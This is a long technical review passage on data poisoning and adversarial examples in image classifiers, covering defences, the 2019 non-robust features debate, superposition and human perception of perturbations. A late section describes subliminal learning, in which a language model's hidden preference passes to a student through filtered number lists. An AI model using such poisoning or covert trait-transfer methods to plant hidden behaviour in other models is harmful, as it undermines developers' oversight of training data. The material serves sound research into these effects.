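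### Why adversarial training limits the damage

Ordinary training on Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison gave a ResNet-18 a clean accuracy of 7.3%, while adversarial training on the same poison gave 83.0%. Ordinary training on clean data gave 94.6%, and most of the remaining gap comes from adversarial training itself. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports a clean accuracy of 85.1% after adversarial training on clean data and 82.7% after adversarial training on the poison.

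Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training limits the harm any such poison can do. The proof uses two averages. The natural risk R_nat(f, D) is the average loss of a classifier f on examples from a distribution D. The adversarial risk R_adv(f, D) is its average loss after an attacker moves each example to the worst point within the budget ε. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Define the distance between two distributions as the smallest r for which one can turn the first into the second without moving any example further than r or changing any label. This is the ∞-Wasserstein distance.
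2. A poisoner with budget ε can replace the clean distribution D with any distribution D̂ within distance ε of it. The poisoner wants the D̂ that makes an ordinarily trained classifier do worst on D.
3. Distance is symmetric, so D also lies within ε of D̂.
4. The adversarial risk on D̂ equals the highest natural risk on any distribution within ε of D̂, because moving every example to its worst point produces the worst such distribution.
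5. D is one of those distributions, so R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂).

The victim can reduce the right-hand side using only poisoned data. Every clean photograph lies within ε of its poisoned copy and has the same label, so a classifier that is correct everywhere within ε of the copy also classifies the original correctly.

The theorem guarantees only as much clean accuracy as the victim keeps under attack on the poisoned images. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 46% accuracy under attack on ordinary CIFAR-10. If a victim did equally well on poisoned images, the theorem would guarantee only 46% clean accuracy, far less than the 83% Fowl and colleagues measured.

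### Reliance on non-robust features

Tao and colleagues explain the recovery with their artificial model, in which the poison moves the mean of each non-robust feature from ηy to −ηy. During adversarial training with the same 2η budget as the poison, the attack can move the mean back to ηy, so using the feature in reverse no longer helps. Using it in the correct direction would be even worse on the poisoned data. The best linear classifier therefore uses only the robust feature.

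With noise of standard deviation 1, this gives a clean accuracy of Φ(1), about 84%, however many non-robust features there are. In the earlier case with 40,000 of them, ordinary training on the poisoned data gave 9%, and ordinary training on clean data gave 99%. The model thus accounts for both the recovery from 9% and the shortfall from 99%, because adversarial training discards misleading features that would have been useful in clean data.

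The model also implies that the victim needs only half the poisoner's budget. After the attack, the mean of each non-robust feature is only η away from zero, so a training budget of η is enough to make the feature worthless. Measurements in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* fit this surprisingly well. The poison had a budget of 8/255:

| Adversarial training budget | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
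|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.5% | 11.2% |
| 2/255 | 92.0% | 22.5% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| 6/255 | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 82.7% |

Tao and colleagues likewise found that a training budget of about 0.25 worked best against a class-targeted poison with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The close match may be partly luck, since real features vary in strength. But the theorem guarantees nothing when the victim's budget is smaller than the poisoner's, so it doesn't explain the recovery at 4/255. Reduced reliance on non-robust features can explain that recovery.

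### Does the defence depend on what the perturbations contain?

Tao and colleagues tested six types of perturbation on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Different for each image, towards a fixed wrong class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Shared by each class, towards a fixed wrong class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| Different for each image, towards its own class | 61.4% | 86.7% |
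| Shared by each class, towards its own class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern for each class | 10.1% | 84.6% |
| Feng and colleagues' trained noise generator | 15.8% | 82.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. Adversarial training worked about as well against random patterns as against features of other classes, as expected from the theorem, so the recovery alone is poor evidence for the feature account.

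Under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, adversarial training with a budget of about 0.1 removed most of the effect of random patterns, while a budget of 0.25 worked best against class-targeted perturbations. Adding random noise during training, instead of a worst-case attack, raised accuracy on the class-targeted poison only from 15.7% to 17.3%.

Adversarial training with the seven PGD steps that Tao and colleagues used takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training, because each parameter update needs seven extra gradient computations. It also reduces accuracy, and the loss is much larger on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.1% to 47.9% under adversarial training, even without poison.

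### Mixing in clean images

A victim may have some images that the poisoner never touched, for example from an earlier download. Fowl and colleagues varied the clean share of the training set and compared each mixture with training on the clean images alone:

| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, with poisoned images | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, with poisoned images |
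|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

The feature account explains why a few clean images help so much. As in the 401-number example, clean images make the non-robust features a less reliable guide to the label. A network that has learned the false association misclassifies the clean training images, and the loss on those images stays high until the network finds a rule that fits both clean and poisoned images, such as one based on visible content. However, an arbitrary code would fail in much the same way, because clean images lack the code and the network would have to learn something else to classify them.

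Someone who controls only part of a dataset therefore can't expect to ruin the resulting model. At best, the poison makes that part nearly useless, and the model performs about as well as one trained only on the rest of the data.

A poison can still work when it covers every image of one class and leaves the other classes clean. Fowl and colleagues perturbed the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset and left those of 10,525 others clean. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, poisoning only the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on aeroplanes from 95.9% to 0.2%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 95%. So for someone who wants to keep their face out of a recognition system, the share of their own photographs they can perturb matters much more than the share of the dataset those photographs make up.

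The feature account does not easily explain the aeroplane result. If the attack pushed aeroplanes towards "cat", cat features would appear both in clean photographs labelled "cat" and in perturbed ones labelled "aeroplane". Only the visible content would reliably separate the two, so the network should still learn what aeroplanes look like. A simpler explanation is that the network uses the perturbation as a mark of the class, which clean aeroplanes lack. Error-minimising noise, which is not targeted at another class, had almost the same effect, leaving 2.2% accuracy on aeroplanes. Alternatively, PGD may add cat features so strong that the network can distinguish them from those of real cats.

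### Augmentation and compression

Most ordinary augmentations barely weaken these poisons. Fowl and colleagues measured 8.1% clean accuracy with Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, 10.1% with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, and 15.9% with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Random noise gave 6.6% and Gaussian smoothing 11.9%. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each image and adds noise to the gradients, reached only 24.6%. These results are unsurprising under the feature account, since cropping or blending images does not stop the wrong features from accompanying the labels.

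Heavy compression works much better. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* tested Image Shortcut Squeezing, a defence that simplifies the training images with methods such as JPEG compression. Models trained on poisoned images treated this way reached 82.5% clean accuracy, compared with 82.7% for models trained on clean images treated the same way. The defence removed almost all of the poison's effect, but the loss of image detail lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

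JPEG compression discards fine, high-frequency detail. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) found that perturbations designed to disrupt image generators tend to lie at high frequencies, and that compression replaces them with something like random error. If the same holds for classifier poisons, compression would remove many non-robust features and leave the visible shapes. But compression also defeats poisons made of synthetic patterns, so its success doesn't favor either explanation. The loss of fine detail may not fully explain that success either, since Gaussian smoothing also removes fine detail and did not help.

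A defence called UEraser applies several strong distortions to each training image and keeps the version with the highest loss. It reached 70.7% on the adversarial poison in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* and 88.4% in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (Dang, Sura and Xiong, 2026). The training settings differed, which may explain the gap.

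Dang and colleagues also developed a method that learns which distortions most disrupt a network trained on poisoned data. After they tuned it on error-minimising noise, it reached 80.0% accuracy on the adversarial poison but only 22.1% on autoregressive noise, a synthetic pattern in which each pixel depends on its neighbours. They attribute the difference to a shortcut shared by error-minimising and adversarial perturbations, because both are linearly separable and autoregressive noise is not. The 80.0% figure may be unreliable, because the results table lists the same value for error-minimising noise, and a second value is also identical for the two poisons.

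### Shortcuts or useful features?

Measurements of the linear separability of adversarial perturbations differ. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that a linear classifier could match every perturbation to its label. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reported linear-classifier accuracy of 86.5% on the perturbations alone and 57.0% on the poisoned images, compared with 48.0% on clean images. Accuracy on images with error-minimising noise was 99.4%. A linear shortcut is therefore much harder to use once adversarial perturbations are added to photographs.

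The poison also fails against simple networks. A two-layer fully connected network reached 55.8% accuracy after training on the adversarial poison and 56.2% after training on clean data. Error-minimising noise cut its accuracy to 32.5%. If the adversarial poison worked mainly as a linear shortcut, it should have harmed this network too. It seems instead to depend on patterns that deeper convolutional networks learn. Those patterns may not be features of other classes, however, since autoregressive noise contains none and also fails against simple networks.

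Sandoval-Segura and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that poisoned networks learn useful features. They took networks trained on poisoned data, fixed everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. This gave 70.0% clean accuracy for the adversarial poison, compared with 39.6% for error-minimising noise and 36.0% for a network with random, untrained parameters. With random class patterns the best result was 66.8%, but it came from early in training, before the patterns had displaced the useful features. With adversarial perturbations, the features became more useful as training continued. This is what one would expect if the perturbations contain real features of other classes and mainly the labels are wrong. (As a defence the method has little value, because ordinary training on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, gave Fowl and colleagues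 82.3%.)

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* proposes a more general explanation, that effective poisons reduce the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and for their poisoned copies. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Across the poisons tested, the size of this reduction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy, compared with 0.28 for the linear separability of the poisoned images. The feature account is compatible with this, since replacing cat features with frog features should make the network's responses to the clean and poisoned images less alike. But mutual information also falls for poisons made of arbitrary patterns, so it can't be used to identify what a perturbation contains.

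The same work used this idea to build a poison that makes a network's features for images of the same class as similar as possible, without pushing the images towards any wrong class. Clean accuracy was 10.0% after ordinary training and 70.6% after adversarial training with the full 8/255 budget, the latter about 12 points lower than with the adversarial poison. Compression still restored accuracy to 81.4%.

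## Does the hidden signal come from the data or from the network that made the perturbations?

The signal comes from the data by way of the crafting model, which learns patterns from ordinary photographs. The attack then adds some of those patterns to other pictures. Critics argued in 2019 that networks trained on the altered pictures might be learning something else, such as faint visible features, the crafting model's own decisions or the quirks of one trained network. These effects are all real, and some probably raised the random-target score, but none explains why networks trained on the shifted-target set recognise clean images.

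### Leakage of robust features

When target classes are chosen at random, a new network can learn from the slight changes the attack makes to robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much a classifier could gain this way.

Goh needed features that were certain to be robust, and took them from a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. Its ten outputs, one for each class, are weighted sums of pixel values. The effect of the worst possible perturbation on a weighted sum can be calculated directly, so a weak attack can't make a feature look more robust than it is. Under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.25, each of the ten features still indicated its own class on average, and at least 80% of the classifier's predictions on test images stayed the same.

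Goh then trained a new linear classifier that received only these ten numbers for each image. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images when trained on the random-target set, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the shifted-target set. Robust features therefore help a network that learns from random targets and mislead one that learns from shifted targets.

Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues reported 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet, but Goh's features come from CIFAR-10, where the random-target score was 63.3%. (Goh's 44% total for shifted targets is the correct CIFAR-10 figure.) With a total of 63.3%, leakage could account for about 37% of the random-target score instead of 27%. If only accuracy above the 10% chance level counts, the share is about a quarter.

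These shares could be too low or too high. Goh describes 23.5% as a weak lower bound, since robust features from a deep network would probably predict more than ten weighted sums can. But the result shows only what a classifier could learn from robust features, and a network that can also use stronger non-robust features may hardly rely on the robust ones. Goh certified the features for perturbations of up to 0.25, while the attack that built the sets could make changes of up to 0.5, so some features might not count as robust at the larger size. The score of 6.81% suggests that this made little difference, because features that the attack had reversed would have pushed accuracy above chance.

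The 2019 control, which used an adversarially trained crafting model, gave similar scores of 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with shifted ones. Goh restricted the features that the new classifier could use, while the control restricted the features that the attack could change. It may be partly a coincidence that both methods put the contribution of robust features near 25%, but in both the contribution was positive for random targets and negative for shifted ones.

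Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and reply that they designed the shifted-target set to deal with this problem. Goh agrees that the shifted-target result is more reliable and finds it plausible that non-robust features produced most of that accuracy. Leakage is therefore a reason to rely on the shifted-target accuracy of 43.7% rather than the random-target accuracy of 63.3%.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

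Distillation means training a new network to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the 2019 experiment is an indirect form of distillation. A trained network determined which pictures went with which wrong labels, so the training set contains information about that network, and a new network can partly recover that information. If so, the perturbations are not necessary for the new network to learn.

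To show this, Wallace built a training set with wrong labels and no perturbations:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data. It reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set.
2. Use it to label all 50,000 training images.
3. Discard every image that it labelled correctly, which leaves 18,768 images with wrong labels.
4. Train a new ResNet-18 from random parameters on those images alone.

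The new network classified 49.7% of clean test images correctly, although it had never seen a correct label.

In a related experiment, Wallace trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to 99.1% accuracy. This network then labelled the pictures in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the labelled clothing recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the brightness and contrast statistics of the clothing pictures to match those of the digits.

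Engstrom and colleagues reply that distillation could mean either that a new network recovers the old one's parameters or that it learns to use the same features. They rule out the first because networks with other architectures, which have no matching parameters, also learned from ResNet-50's perturbations. They argue that the second is their own hypothesis, because a new network could not score well on clean images by copying features that are useless for classifying them. They add that ordinary training is a kind of feature distillation from the people who labelled the photographs.

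They explain Wallace's first experiment in the same way. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A new network trained on this picture also learns to associate green with "frog", which is often correct on real photographs. The mistakes are informative because the pictures contain something typical of the class they were mistaken for.

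In Wallace's set, the wrong label was the first network's own prediction for the picture. In the relabelled sets, it was drawn at random (random-target) or set by a fixed rule (shifted-target). The labels in those two sets therefore reveal nothing about how the crafting model classifies a particular picture, and everything the new network learns about that model must come from the changed pixels. Wallace's experiment shows that a network can learn from mistakes without perturbations, but not that the perturbations in the 2019 experiment had no effect.

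Wallace's third experiment is harder to reconcile with the feature account. It used 32 random points in a square, each with a random label. A small network learned all 32 labels. Wallace then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each direction to change the network's predictions, and trained a new network on the moved points, using the wrong predictions as labels. The new network predicted the original labels for 23 of the 32 original points. Random guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time. Because the labels were random, there were no real features to learn, so the moved points must have conveyed what the first network had memorised.

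Perturbations can therefore transmit what a network has memorised as well as useful features. But memorisation can't explain the CIFAR-10 scores. Wallace tested the new network on the same 32 points that the first network had memorised, whereas the 2019 experiment used test images that the crafting model had not been trained on. Memorised details of the training photographs would not help a network classify those test images, so the perturbations must have carried some patterns that hold for CIFAR-10 images in general.

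### How much can the labels alone teach?

Another possibility is that any pictures would work as training data if they were labelled with a trained network's answers. Each labelled picture gives some information about where the network draws the boundary between classes, and enough of them might reveal the whole boundary. Engstrom and colleagues doubt this for large networks. About d + 1 suitable points can determine a linear classifier with d inputs, but deep networks can fit almost any labelling of their training data, so many different boundaries can match the same set of answers. They point out that Milli and colleagues tried and failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

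The clothing experiment shows that real pictures from another domain can work much better than noise, at least for a small network and an easy task. Fowl and colleagues ran a comparable test on CIFAR-10. They used their crafting model, which was trained on animals and vehicles, to label photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, then trained five architectures on the results. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 30.2% for ResNet-18, 31.1% for VGG19, 34.2% for MobileNetV2, 40.3% for DenseNet-121 and 40.7% for GoogLeNet. The same architectures reached 74% to 79% when trained on adversarial CIFAR-10 images labelled by the same crafting model.

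| Training images | Source of the labels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CIFAR-10 images that a weak network got wrong | The weak network | 49.7% |
| Unmodified house numbers | A CIFAR-10 network | 30.2–40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 images after an untargeted attack | The crafting model | 74.3–79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images perturbed towards random targets | Random draw | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10 images perturbed towards shifted targets | Fixed rule | 43.7% |

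Fowl and colleagues conclude that the adversarial images contain useful features of CIFAR-10 classes. The gap of nearly 40 points or more supports this conclusion, but the control is imperfect. House numbers look alike, and the crafting model may have given most of them only a few of the ten labels, which would limit what a new network could learn. The scores of 30% to 41% are also far above chance, so a new network can partly imitate the crafting model from its labels alone.

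In an untargeted attack, the crafting model determines the wrong class, as in Wallace's experiment. If a particular dog already looks a little like a cat, the attack will probably turn it into a cat, and the new label will match something that was in the original picture. This match may have contributed to the 79%. A better control would give each unmodified CIFAR-10 image the label that the attack would have produced. Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted images, including the aeroplanes from which a network learned to recognise cats, avoid this problem because a fixed rule chose the wrong class.

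### Perturbations that belong to one network

The best evidence against simple imitation comes from Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one network and no others. Networks learn less from these than from ordinary perturbations. If a network could learn from any picture paired with another network's answer, both kinds should work equally well, because the attacked network gives the target class just as reliably for both.

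Nakkiran gives the example of an attack that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as an aeroplane. Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that follows the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, and a new network could learn from the blue. The gradient may also contain changes that affect only the network under attack. Nakkiran's modified loss, which keeps ten other networks predicting the original class, is meant to leave only those changes. A more direct version takes the attacked network's gradient towards the target class and subtracts the average of the ten networks' gradients towards it, which removes whatever they have in common. Nakkiran found that this worked well for small perturbation budgets, but the modified loss was easier to optimise for larger ones.

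The results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 were:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Newly trained network gives the target class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the shifted-target set: accuracy on true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the shifted-target set: accuracy on shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The perturbations fooled neither the ten networks that Nakkiran had used to design them nor a newly trained one. A network trained on them also learned nothing from them about the true classes. It learned the visible rule instead, and labelled a clean dog "frog" or a clean deer "dog" in 75.9% of cases.

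Engstrom and colleagues cite this result as evidence against Wallace's explanation. In both training sets, the labels look wrong but match the attacked network's answers, so if that match were the whole explanation, both sets should give the same outcome. Stronger features of the original class cannot fully explain the difference, because Crawford and colleagues found accuracy close to chance with random targets too.

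Nakkiran's perturbations should also be weak poisons, by the label-permutation argument. A network trained on them should keep a clean accuracy of 75.9% under the ℓ∞ budget and 70.8% under the ℓ2 budget. These figures are deduced from the shifted-label scores, not measured on poisoned networks, but they suggest that an attack has to transfer to other networks to be an effective poison.

Nakkiran disagrees with Engstrom and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Both consider whether adversarial examples exploit errors ("bugs") in the classifier or patterns that really do predict the class. Engstrom and colleagues explain how the relabelling experiment distinguishes the two cases. Suppose a classifier gives a large weight to a quantity unrelated to the classes. An attacker can fool the classifier by nudging that quantity, but a new network trained on the nudged images would rely on the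 same useless quantity and fail on clean images. Training on ordinary PGD examples did not produce this failure, but training on examples from Nakkiran's attack did. Nakkiran concludes that both kinds of adversarial example exist and that the attack method determines which kind the researcher sees. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to deny that bugs exist, only to claim that removing them would not remove adversarial examples.

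### Where do the bugs come from?

Nakkiran's black and white squares show how a network can acquire such bugs when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran argues that the network first learns the correct boundary, halfway between black and white. With continued training, it also has to fit the wrong labels, which means giving opposite answers to pictures that differ only in slight pixel noise. Its output therefore has to change very steeply over short distances. Both the wrong labels and the pixel noise are necessary. Without the noise, all black pictures would be identical, and no network could give them different labels.

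Here the weakness comes from the training sample and how the network fits it, not from any feature of black or white squares. The network design alone doesn't determine it either. Engstrom and colleagues note that the same kind of network stays robust on this task if no labels are wrong or if training stops before it overfits. They take this as support for their view that the training data help determine whether a standard network becomes vulnerable.

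Crawford and colleagues looked for signs of the same steepness in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each attack by how much its perturbation changed the answers of four separately trained networks, and treated attacks with scores near 0 as bugs. The loss rose sharply around bugs in every direction they plotted, but around attacks that use shared features it was about as flat as around ordinary photographs. A small random change to the picture is therefore much more likely to undo a bug than to undo an attack that uses shared features.

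They then used a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, for three ways of training the same architecture:

| Perturbation budget (ℓ∞) | Standard training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
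| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

SAM more than halved the share of bugs at small budgets and raised accuracy under the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%, but it did not protect the shared features. Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation that could change those features enough to fool the network. Its average ℓ2 size was 0.38 with both standard training and SAM, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training.

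The result supports Nakkiran's claim that bugs and non-robust features both exist, because a training method should not be able to reduce one and leave the other untouched if they were the same weakness. It also helps explain why the 2019 experiment found features. Ilyas and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 change of 0.5, somewhat more than the 0.38 that an attack needs on average to alter shared features. With a much smaller budget, many of the successful attacks would have exploited bugs, and a network trained on the relabelled images would probably have learned much less. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the relabelling experiment across a range of budgets.

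Crawford and colleagues caution that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, and that even an attack designed to produce only bugs may change some shared features.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the weakness to the way a network stores features. A layer with n units has at most n perpendicular directions, but a network can represent many more features than that, if few of them are active at once, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it.

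Interference between features is normally small and partly cancels out, and the network can learn to filter it out by requiring a minimum level of activation. But an attacker can make it add up. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Activating one of them by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the network's reading for "cat", but activating all 50 by 0.1 each adds 0.5. The picture then contains slight traces of 50 unrelated features, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. The same method works again at the next layer, so the errors can grow as they pass through the network.

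Gorton and Lewis tested this on small models trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the models to store more of them in superposition, and models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for one dip in vulnerability where the models stored features in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. The average interference between features was about twice as high in an ordinary model as in a robust one.

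The evidence from real networks is less direct, because no one can yet measure or control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The approximation was more accurate for robust ResNet-18 networks than for ordinary ones, which suggests that the robust networks had less superposition. PGD images also activated more features than clean images did. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8, compared with factors of 1.1 to 1.4 in earlier stages.

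This account lies between the two sides of the 2019 debate. The features are real and come from the data, but the attack succeeds because the network stores them too close together. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn from relabelled adversarial images because the attacks "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". They did not run the relabelling experiment, and their explanation works only if separately trained networks store features in similar arrangements, perhaps because the data determine which features rarely occur together. If the 50 features overlap with "cat" only in the crafting model, a new network trained on the pictures will learn to connect 50 irrelevant traces with the label "cat", which will not help it recognise real cats.

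The results also have other possible explanations. A network that represents more features gives an attacker more features to change, whether or not they interfere. A picture with features of both a dog and a cat should activate more features than a picture of a dog, though probably not 2.8 times as many. Gorton and Lewis say that their experiments don't show how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition.

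### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, an effect in language models that looks very similar to learning from relabelled images but depends much more on the network. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model trained on the rest often starts to name owls as its favourite animal.

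As with the relabelled images, the training data seem to have nothing to do with what the student learns. But in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the student had to start from the same parameters as the teacher. A simplified version of their argument explains why. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its preference. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. One gradient step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is

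Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves towards it, whatever the input is. The argument requires J to be the same for both models. If the student starts from other parameters, its J is different and the guarantee disappears.

A version with images makes the contrast with the 2019 experiment clearer. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) uses a small network with 13 outputs, ten for the MNIST digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the ten digit outputs. The other three change only because they share the network's earlier layers, as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains. The student starts from the teacher's original parameters and learns to reproduce the three meaningless outputs on images of pure noise. Its training data contain no digits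 or digit labels, but in Cloud and colleagues' version of the experiment, such a student classified more than half of real digits correctly.

In Wallace's clothing experiment, by contrast, the new network started from its own random parameters. It could learn about digits because the labels were digits and the clothing pictures showed which shapes the first network associated with each digit. A student can learn about digits from the three meaningless outputs only if it shares the teacher's starting parameters.

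Later work has shown that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number lists and compared each one with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher. Their results for small models called Pythia show how much a shared origin matters:

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students |
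|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Some of the signal transfers between models, but most does not. The gap was smaller for OLMo, another family of models, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting parameters and the training text differed.

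*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters failed to transfer to a student built on a different base model. A teacher that was good at counting letters improved a student's accuracy through answers to unrelated instructions, in one setup by 32.5 points to 59.8%. The student with the different base model reached only 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. That student could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

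Experiments on the mechanism also point to the network as the source. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to a direction in the model's internal activity that partly depends on the individual model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested whether accidental connections in the parameters carry the signal by adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's parameters. The shared noise made subliminal learning substantially stronger. Because the noise contained no information about the world, it could only have added accidental connections that the two models shared.

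The new networks trained on relabelled images in the 2019 experiment started from fresh random parameters, and in several cases had a different architecture from the crafting model. Subliminal learning through numbers is weak or absent under those conditions, but the image classifiers still reached accuracies of roughly 25% to 50% with shifted targets. The comparison is loose, because a preference for owls differs in kind from the ability to recognise ten classes. Still, it suggests that the perturbations contain patterns that a new network can find and use without sharing anything with the crafting model.

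Language models show a similar divide between signals in the data and signals in the network. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers, and filters remove every mention of its preference. This preference does pass between different base models. According to Feng, Springer and colleagues, later studies found that this is probably because the filtered answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, which human readers and language models could often identify.

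## What does the result show about features that humans cannot perceive?

The result shows that a pattern can tell a network which class an image belongs to even if people do not notice the pattern or cannot make sense of it. Discussions of adversarial perturbations often run together three separate claims:

- The perturbation is too faint to see.
- It means nothing to a person, even when amplified.
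- It contains no information about the class.

The 2019 experiment refutes the claim that the perturbations contain no information, because networks that learned from them recognised ordinary photographs. It supports the claim that they are too faint to see, since the altered images look almost identical to the originals. It only suggests that they would be meaningless to people if amplified. Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans", but they tested only networks. Their definition also leaves open whether people can see or understand such features, since it requires only that a perturbation within the budget can reverse the feature.

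### Can people see the perturbations?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They crafted the perturbations with ten networks at once and added a layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255 (the ℓ∞ budget), four times the usual 8, so people could notice the changes on the screen.

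People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation is a good control because it is just as large but no longer lines up with the picture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and estimate that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

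Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both of the available answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the target class more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the maximum perturbation to between 2 and 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side, such as one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Always picking the more distorted version would not help, because the right choice depended on the question.

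On average, people chose the version perturbed towards the named class 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With a perturbation budget of only two levels, they chose it on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. A person could score 52% by following the perturbation on 4% of trials and guessing on the rest, but the network would have to follow it on about 71% to reach its score. The human effect is tiny, but it was too consistent across participants to be due to chance.

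"Imperceptible" can mean that people do not notice a change or that the change does not affect their judgement. Researchers often use the word for any perturbation within a small budget, as Huang and colleagues did for changes of 8/255. Changes a quarter of that size can slightly bias people who compare two versions of a picture. However, people make few errors when they name what a single picture shows, even with a budget of 16/255. It would be more accurate to call the perturbations too faint to change the label a person gives, which is all the 2019 experiment requires.

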